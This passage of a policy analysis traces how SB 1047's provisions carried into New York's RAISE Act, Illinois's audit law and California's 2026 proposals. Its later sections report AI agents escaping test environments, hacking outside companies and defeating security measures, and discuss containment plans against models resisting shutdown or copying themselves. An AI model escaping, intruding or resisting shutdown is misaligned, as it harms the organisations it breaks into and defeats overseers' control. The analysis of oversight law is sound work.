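Bores left out SB 1047's full shutdown requirement, its duties on cloud operators, its Board of Frontier Models and its public computing cluster. Dropping the shutdown requirement avoided the argument over open-weight models.

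Much of the rest of SB 1047 reappeared in the RAISE Act. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) of 27 March, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing. It required a published safety and security protocol and a yearly outside audit, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and protected contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. It also repeated some of SB 1047's more obscure clauses, such as those against contracts and company structures designed to escape liability. Developers had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had happened, which is also SB 1047's wording. Bores is very unlikely to have arrived at all of this independently.

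He also made his own changes. The New York bill set the threshold for "mass casualties", for which SB 1047 had given no number, at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The maximum fine for a first violation was 5% of computing costs, half of SB 1047's rate, but it was based on the cost of all the developer's frontier models and could be imposed even if no harm had occurred.

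Bores told Transformer that he wrote the bill because companies weren't keeping the safety promises they had made to the White House in 2023. SB 1047 had drawn on similar promises. The promises may explain why Bores wanted a law, but not why his draft shared so many clauses with Wiener's.

### The version that passed in June 2025

The Legislature passed the bill on 12 June by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Both majorities exceeded the 42 Senate votes and 100 Assembly votes needed to override a veto.

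Before Hochul's changes, lawmakers had already removed the yearly audits, the whistleblower section, the clauses on contracts and company structures, and a requirement that newcomers publish a safety plan before training their first frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the emphasis on transparency in that year's state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and noted that the bills departed from SB 1047's liability provisions.

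The passed text, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still more than a transparency bill. It covered any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The company in the earlier example, with its $150 million training run, would have qualified even if it had no revenue at all. Before deploying the model, it would have had to:

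- publish a safety and security protocol and send it to the state
- keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests
- put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm

The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. SB 53 sets no such minimum for a company's framework.

Transformer described the release ban as a way to make companies act on their own test results. The ban's text was broader. It did not mention those tests, so the attorney general could have argued that a risk was unreasonable even if the developer had found nothing wrong. "Deploy" also included the company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have used a dangerous model for ordinary internal work either.

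Developers had 72 hours to report safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights counted even if no one had been hurt, as long as it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The maximum fine was now a flat $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For the company in the example, the first-violation maximum rose from $7.5 million under the March text to $10 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on its frontier models, it fell from $100 million to $10 million.

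The bill also partly answered the complaint that SB 1047 would punish developers for crimes they could not foresee. Harm inflicted by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

### Hochul's counter-proposal

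When Newsom signed SB 53, Bores and Gounardes treated it as an argument for their own bill in a release titled *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*. AI companies instead urged Hochul to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's law. SB 53 probably made an outright veto less likely, but it also gave opponents a milder text to ask for. Trade groups were lobbying hard by then. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year.

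On 9 December 2025, Hochul sent the bill back with its entire text replaced by language close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Axios relied on anonymous sources, as did Lapowsky's earlier report, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. But the reporter for Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) saw the proposed changes and described them similarly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounted that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused the changes. That week, a pro-AI political committee began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress.

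At first, neither Governor Hochul nor the bill's sponsors would compromise, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she treated her proposal as a best offer. The sponsors eventually won back the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul's draft had lengthened to SB 53's 15 days. They also won a new state office with power to make rules and a fine of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In a smaller change, companies would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California's law has them describe how they "approach" risks.

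Hochul signed the June text of the bill on 19 December 2025 because the agreed changes needed a chapter amendment. Schwartz (2026), in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, noted that those changes were still not law on 5 January. By its own terms, the June text took effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Read literally, the June text therefore banned the release of dangerous models in New York for eight days, although Hochul had approved the bill only on condition that the Legislature amend it.

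In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair, since the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk or an "appropriate" safeguard. But the amendment mostly solved this by removing those standards, though legislators could have defined them instead. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) suggested in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the change was also likely made because SB 53's approach seemed less exposed to industry backlash.

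### What changed in the law

The table compares the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as first written, as passed, and as amended.

| | March 2025 | June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
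| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk | The same | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
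| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold affects well-funded companies that sell little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models without yet earning revenue. If it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, it would have had full duties under the June text. Under the amended law, it would have only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers, with no fine for breaking them. Axios' source said the June text would also have covered future models from foreign developers such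 as DeepSeek.

In the amended law, the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline but replaced the June definition of an incident with SB 53's, so the deadline doesn't apply to stolen weights until someone is hurt. The June definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. It would probably have covered the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026, if their escape showed an increased risk of critical harm.

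A few of the changes made the law stricter. The lower casualty threshold came from SB 53, as did the duty to send the state regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. The new office goes beyond California's law because it can require companies to report or publish more than the statute lists, and it charges large developers for its running costs. To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts.

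The office resembles the fee-funded Frontier Model Division that California's legislators cut from SB 1047. Bores had chosen not to create a new body in his first draft. The Department of Financial Services already charges the banks and insurers it supervises for the cost of supervision, and that is at least as likely a model for the office as SB 1047.

### How the rewrite hides the bill's origins

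The chapter amendment repealed and replaced the original RAISE article. It changed "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk" and the "safety and security protocol" to a "frontier AI framework". Phillips-Robins and Singer found that the amended law copies SB 53 directly in many places, including most of its opening findings.

The RAISE Act existed because Bores had set out to revive SB 1047, but Hochul replaced most of its text with language from SB 53, the California law of 2025 that also succeeded SB 1047. The main piece of SB 1047's own wording to survive in New York's amended law is the 72-hour clause, with its reference to "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". SB 53 has no equivalent, and the clause came from SB 1047 through Bores's first text.

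The definitions and disclosure rules in New York's law match California's because New York's governor asked for them to be copied. The match is therefore weak evidence that the two legislatures independently weighed the same ideas and agreed on them. New York's Legislature had voted overwhelmingly for a different version of the bill in June 2025.

SB 1047's contribution to New York's final law is also hard to judge from the law's text. Without the RAISE Act, Hochul would have had no bill to rewrite in December 2025. But New York might still have adopted SB 53's rules later, since legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced similar bills by February 2026.

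### Dilution or a shared standard

Critics argued that the rewrite removed what made the bill worth passing. The American Prospect pointed out that Hochul's draft dropped the release ban and replaced a protocol that companies had to follow with a framework describing their general approach. The criticism of the framework only partly applies to the final law, which requires developers to publish detailed frameworks and comply with them. But developers can still choose how demanding their frameworks are, and the final law does not include the release ban.

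Copying SB 53 also limits what a second law can add. Large developers already have to publish a framework and risk assessments for California, and anyone in New York can read them online. Most of the extra benefit must come from the few differences between the laws, mainly the faster reporting and the new office. A second law could also be a backup if California repealed its own or failed to enforce it.

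Phillips-Robins and Singer argue for a shared standard. Opponents of state AI laws had said Congress must override them to spare companies dozens of conflicting rules, and that argument is weaker when two large states have nearly the same rules. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the outcome. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction". A leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Phillips-Robins and Singer saw this as a sign that such laws were no longer the administration's main targets, but the lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought both laws could still be prime targets for a federal challenge.

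The argument about compliance costs is weaker than the political one. The June version of the RAISE Act would have added work and legal risk, but a company could have obeyed both it and SB 53, since California's law does not require anyone to release a dangerous model. The political benefit is more plausible, because a law that Congress overrides protects nobody. Whether that benefit justified giving up the release ban depends on how likely Congress was to act and whether the milder text made that less likely, and both are hard to judge. Two attempts to block state AI laws had already failed in Congress in 2025, before Hochul sent back her draft, which suggests that she may have given up more than she needed to.

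Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. Supporters of stricter rules have since proposed a RAISE Act 2.0.

### Preparing for January 2027

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reported that in November 2026 the state opened a portal through which large frontier developers must register by that date. The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. A state spokesperson would not say how the office would act against a company that fails to register. The law allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file, or about $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. The ban on operating without a filed statement could be a much stronger sanction, but the law doesn't explain how the office would enforce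 it.

On 17 November the attorney general, who brings lawsuits under the act, announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Department of Financial Services has also told developers to send their summaries of internal risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Phillips-Robins and Singer warned in February that neither state's law explains how officials should analyse such reports.

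A research centre at Binghamton University could restore some of the outside checking that legislators cut from the bill in the spring of 2025. Hochul launched the centre alongside the portal, with $55 million in donations and other capital. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The March text would have required developers to give auditors the unredacted documents they needed, but the RAISE Act does not require them to give the centre access to unreleased models or internal test records. Unless companies cooperate or DIGIT writes new rules, the centre will have to work mainly from what companies publish and the models they release.

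## Illinois, other states and the return of outside audits in 2026

Illinois brought back the yearly outside audit that legislators had cut from the California and New York bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost two years earlier, would have started them in 2026.

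### What Illinois copied

Apart from the audits, SB 315 is mostly SB 53 with New York's changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. It also has California's whistleblower rules, which New York left out. New York's law supplied the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations, and the yearly filing and fees for large developers.

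Illinois generally chose the stricter version where the two earlier laws differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But, like those laws, its act doesn't require a developer to report the theft of model weights until someone is hurt.

The Illinois law treats harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, wrongly gives the property figure as $1 million. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give the right figures for Illinois but put New York's threshold at 100 people, which was true only before the chapter amendment.

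Illinois also made some smaller additions. Its law bars cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The state must also let a company comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires independent audits too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York set no such condition. If Congress passed a reporting law without audits, companies would still have to comply with Illinois's law separately, unless Congress also overrode it.

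Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028. The delay for frameworks makes little difference, because California already requires large developers to publish them.

### The audit, step by step

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2029 would qualify at the start of 2030 and need an auditor from April.

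The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring specialists in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a large body of established rules, but frontier AI safety has no rules as settled.

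The technology trade group TechNet objected on this ground. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection is reasonable for the parts of the audit that call for judgement, such as whether a company gives its safety staff enough authority. It is weaker for the factual parts, because an auditor doesn't need a national standard to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised in its own framework.

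The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor then writes and signs a report stating whether the company has "substantially complied" and describing any material deviations and the reasons for them. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's own methods and any conflicts of interest.

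Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

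Only the company and the auditor are certain to see the full report. State officials can ask for it, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. DLA Piper found no provision explicitly entitling any state body to the unredacted version. The law does exempt unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the audit clause gives the attorney general no way to check whether a company has labelled an embarrassing failure a trade secret.

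A company that fails to have an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. If each missed audit counted as one violation, missing three in a row would cost at most $7 million.

The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the law, which covers the safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on misleading statements. The auditor doesn't have to examine compliance with the duty to report incidents or the whistleblower rules, which are in other sections.

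Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the audits have a more basic limit. A company could follow its framework exactly for a model, and the auditor could confirm this, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted outsiders to judge how risky a model is and whether it is ready for release.

### Where the audit clause came from

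The wording of the audit clause comes from SB 1047 by way of New York. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first version on 11 May 2026, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). The amendment requires an audit report to contain the same four items as SB 1047 did, in the same order and nearly the same words. Both require an assessment of the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", a phrase that two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen independently.

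The first text of the RAISE Act, which the New York State Legislature printed in March 2025, contains the same list. It also starts the audit duty 90 days after a company first qualifies, as the Illinois draft does and SB 1047 does not. Whoever drafted the Illinois clause therefore had New York's bill and may never have looked at California's.

Another phrase suggests that the drafter also had a later version of the RAISE Act. The Illinois draft let officials see the audit report with redactions "only to the extent required by federal law". The March text does not contain that limit, but the version that passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), does. There it applies to safety protocols, because the audit clause had been removed by then.

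The table follows the clause from California to Illinois.

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | RAISE Act, March 2025 | SB 315, 11 May 2026 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits start | 2026 | When the act takes effect | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor follows | Best practices and state regulations | Best practices | Best practices | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Report covers | Any noncompliance found | Any noncompliance found | Any noncompliance found | Material deviations |
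| Officials can ask for | The unredacted report | The unredacted report | The report with only the redactions federal law requires | The report with the company's redactions |
| Clause bars financial ties and pay that depends on results | No | No | No | Yes |

The changes that Illinois legislators made in May 2026 gave companies more time and more control over what the state sees, but also made the auditors more independent. The edits also left an unclear phrase in the enacted law, which mentions senior staff responsible for "such implementation" although nothing else in the sentence mentions implementation. DLA Piper had to guess that the phrase refers to the safety framework. The first draft said "ensuring compliance", which was clear.

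The inherited clause also covers less in Illinois than it would have in California. SB 1047 and SB 315 both require an audit of compliance with "this section", but those sections contain very different duties. SB 1047's included the full shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care, incident reporting and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor in California might have had to report that a company should not have released its model, whereas an auditor in Illinois reports on whether the company published what it had to and followed its own plan.

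SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general seek fines against auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules. SB 315 sets no penalty for dishonest or careless auditors.

HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have given Illinois an audit law with different wording. Representative Daniel Didech introduced it in 2025, and he or his drafters had certainly used SB 1047. The Illinois bill's findings repeat a long passage about weapons of mass destruction from SB 1047's findings, and its definition of an employee mentions "covered models and covered model derivatives", two SB 1047 terms that the Illinois bill never defines.

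Didech's audit clause was new in that it required the auditor to identify any part of a company's protocol that was too unclear to determine whether the company had followed it. SB 315 has no such requirement, which is regrettable because a company that writes its own framework has a reason to keep it vague.

Didech's bill required companies to describe the "character and justification" of any redaction, and SB 53 has the same phrase. Wiener added the duty to publish safety documents to SB 53 only in July 2025, after Didech's bill had been through committee, so either the two drafters shared a source or California borrowed from Illinois.

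### One law and four other bills

When SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, it made technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Edly-Allen's amendment replaced the whole text with AI safety provisions. Digital Policy Alert records that the Senate passed the new version on 21 May after four floor amendments, and that the General Assembly gave its final approval on 29 May. The AI text took 18 days to get through the legislature, whereas SB 1047 had taken more than six months. Legislators moved this fast largely because other states had already drafted and debated most of the provisions.

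The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to the software company Airia (2026). All five opponents were Republicans. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

Four other Illinois bills on the subject did not do as well:

- **HB 3506**, Didech's bill, passed a House committee by 14 votes to 8 in March 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, but did not become law.
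- **SB 3312**, which Edly-Allen introduced in February 2026, had the same title as SB 315 and many of the same provisions. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after passing SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026)).
- **SB 3261** combined audits of large frontier developers with child-protection rules for chatbots. Cutinello reported that it would have covered chatbot companies with revenue of only $25 million. It went to the Senate's AI committee on 18 February, the last action that LegiList's *SB 3261* (2026) shows.
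- **SB 3444** would have protected frontier developers from liability for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, according to Fortune (2026). It was still in committee in April, when PPC Land (2026) described its progress.

By this count, one bill in five succeeded, but SB 3312 is counted as a failure even though its sponsor got most of what she wanted through SB 315. Hitchhiker bills in Congress look less successful than they are for the same reason. SB 3444 is a different sort of failure because its main idea is absent from the enacted law, SB 315, which leaves existing rights to sue as they were.

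SB 3312 lost a provision that would have set up a consortium to plan ILCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that closely resembles CalCompute. SB 315 therefore has audits but no computing cluster, whereas California's SB 53 kept CalCompute and lost the audits. The Illinois result doesn't fit the expectation that the least controversial parts of a failed bill return first, but a public cluster costs a state money, while companies pay for their own audits.

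### Who will do the audits

Illinois has created demand for auditors but no official way to identify good ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time for the AI safety community to build the necessary expertise. In California, by contrast, Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 on the supply and oversight of auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require anyone to hire one.

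AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors. The version analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* in 2025 required auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and pay a fee before doing a "covered audit". The text in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* also required them to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to assess whether the methods met industry standards, and to supply evidence for any claim that the methods were accurate. This would partly answer TechNet's complaint.

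However, a covered audit meant one that a state statute requires. Since SB 53 requires none, the register under that definition would not apply to checks that frontier developers arrange voluntarily. If California later adopted an audit duty, the register would already be in place. Meanwhile, an auditor might cite its California enrolment in Illinois as evidence of competence.

The second bill, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards. Under the version the California State Assembly analysed in 2026, a state agency would publish an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. An auditor could use that standard to judge how good a company's precautions are, as well as whether the company follows its own framework. An auditor in Illinois can check only the latter.

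SB 1047 would have had the Government Operations Agency set rules for auditors and keep the law's technical thresholds up to date. AB 1405 also gives that agency a role, but it covers auditors of all kinds of AI systems, and its purpose is broad enough that its author may not have taken the idea from SB 1047.

### Bills in other states

Virginia has been more cautious, with SB 384 directing state officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations would work and what effects it would have. In Congress, two legislators, one from each party, have circulated a draft that would have the federal government license such organisations and require large frontier developers to hire them.

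As of 22 July 2026, DLA Piper counted only three states that required transparency from frontier developers: California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut passed a narrower law than theirs. Legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills similar to SB 53 by February 2026, and Massachusetts also had a proposal, but none of these had become a comparable law by the time of the July count.

The three successes are also not fully independent, because New York's governor had California's text copied into her state's law, and Illinois then copied from both. A bill in Michigan or Utah that resembles SB 53 is evidence that California's enacted law was influential, but it is little evidence that the vetoed bill was. The Illinois audit clause is better evidence of SB 1047's influence, because neither of the laws Illinois used as models contained that wording.

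## The vetoed powers return in autumn 2026

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force at the time, and California officials concluded that the best-known case did not meet the law's reporting threshold. By November, Newsom was asking for several of the powers he had vetoed in 2024, along with some that SB 1047 never contained.

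### Why SB 53 missed the break-ins

In July, agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's view that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, loss of control fits the attack best, but a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent can therefore escape from a test and break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it. The clause on catastrophic risk applies only after harm on a far larger scale.

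The clause on deception is a closer call, because it doesn't require injury and some of the agents in the 2026 cases had defeated their companies' security measures. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An agent can exploit a gap in a network's security without deceiving anyone.

This gap undermines SB 53's main purpose. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Newsom's first expert group helped to write, presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 was supposed to help by making companies disclose evidence. But in its first year, it did not require OpenAI to report one of the events that Newsom later cited as grounds for stricter rules.

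SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed an existing danger without adding to it. That argument is weak while an agent is still loose on the internet, but stronger once the developer has stopped it.

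The vetoed bill would have done less about the tests. Its ban on using a dangerous model had an exception for "training or reasonable evaluation", according to the official summary in *SB 1047*, and the agents escaped during evaluations. The attorney general might have argued that a test is not reasonable if the model can escape from it, but nobody knows whether a court would have agreed. The shutdown duty would have applied from the start of training, though it would have helped only once somebody noticed what the agents were doing.

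Pho reported that Senator Wiener thought the narrower law was a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original draft. SB 1047 did define an incident more broadly. But the veto does not account for all of the narrowing, since legislators also narrowed SB 53's definition in September 2025.

California has also sued OpenAI under other laws. In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). If the suit succeeds, developers may be liable for what their agents do during tests. That liability wouldn't replace a reporting duty, because the state can sue only over incidents it knows about.

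### The September order and the second expert group

On 18 September, Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on changing the state's AI safety laws. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked whether four changes were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits
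- having outsiders verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing outside checks that it works
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the events that companies must report

Independent verification organisations are the private bodies covered by SB 813, which Newsom had signed earlier that month. Most of the four changes have counterparts in SB 1047. In the order's long preamble, Newsom credits SB 53 and the first expert group but doesn't mention SB 1047 or his veto. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) covered that history the same day.

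Newsom named four advisers on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Jason Goldman had been the first White House chief digital officer, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University works on legal and regulatory systems for AI. Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the federal government's AI Safety Institute.

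None of the four had led the 2024 group. They had less than eight weeks, whereas the first group had taken almost nine months. They also started from the governor's list of measures, and all four praised his initiative in the announcement, before they began work. Nelson wrote that the question was "not whether to govern AI, but how". Their support is therefore good evidence that some specialists consider the measures workable, but weaker evidence that the state needs them.

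The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is 85 pages long. Newsom released it in Washington on 18 November, although UA.News dates it 16 November, the deadline for delivering it to him. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* credits the four experts with the recommendations, while the governor's release says the Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted the experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

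### State standards, licensed verifiers and faster reports

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. The report recommends that the state set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency instead. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and assess models throughout training, development and deployment. They would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. By contrast, the Illinois audit law lets a company black out parts of the audit report before officials see it.

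It is less clear who would have to meet the standards. Governor Newsom promised baseline rules for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A rule for every developer would address Newsom's 2024 complaint that small, specialised models can be dangerous too. But it would also cover the start-ups and university laboratories that the earlier bills tried to leave out, so legislators will probably have to choose between the two versions.

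The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked expertise or independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want more work, CalMatters reported. For this reason, the report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies hire them. That would remove much of the pressure, but verifiers would then depend on the officials who assign them.

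Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, adds that the limit would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. Loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack would also become reportable.

The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. Under the current definition, even a 48-hour limit would not have led to a report on Hugging Face. If the deadline runs from discovery, as SB 53's does, it doesn't start until the developer notices the attack. Newsom's order mentioned break-ins that went "undetected for months".

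Legislators will still have to decide what counts as loss of control. An agent that tries to open a blocked website during a test has disobeyed a restriction, but a state office that received a report of every such attempt would struggle to find the serious ones. The first expert group warned about this problem.

Two smaller recommendations would restore parts of SB 1047 that were dropped or left unfunded. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom legislators cut from SB 53, and to former employees. A surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

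### Two kinds of shutdown power

The 2026 report keeps SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to stop a model, and would also let state officials order them to stop one.

A developer would first have to prepare a containment plan with its cloud providers. As Al Bayan describes it, the plan would cover stopping a training run, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a model. Independent testers would check the plan regularly, partly to make sure a model could not resist being turned off or copy parts of itself to other servers.

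If something went wrong, the developer would have first responsibility for containing it. Officials could step in if the developer failed or refused to act. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

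The order would take effect immediately. A developer could challenge it in court, but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge granted a temporary injunction.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop a model | The developer; cloud operators had to be able to cut off customers' computing | The developer, working with its cloud providers |
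| Who checks this ability | A yearly auditor, as part of checking compliance with the bill | Independent testers, at regular intervals |
| Who decides on a shutdown | The developer, under conditions it had written down | The developer first, then state officials if it fails to act |
| When a court becomes involved | Before the state could force a shutdown | After the state's order has taken effect |
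| Protection against needless disruption | The developer had to consider effects on critical infrastructure | Officials must use the least restrictive measure and end it when the danger passes |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Not covered | Hard to disable, as the report acknowledges |

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and a judge might have ordered a developer to shut down its model. The 2026 plan puts the shutdown before the legal argument.

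The case for this is that software can copy itself or attack many targets in the time it takes to arrange a hearing. But officials can be wrong, and a court that rules for the developer a week after the state turns off a model can't undo the disruption to any hospitals, banks or other businesses that depended on it. Requiring the developer to act first reduces this risk. However, a company that recognises an emergency will usually want to stop its own model, so the power is most likely to matter when the company and the state disagree about whether the same facts amount to an emergency. Officials would then need enough technical knowledge to overrule the people who built the system. Unredacted findings from verifiers would help them if the verifiers had tested for the danger in question.

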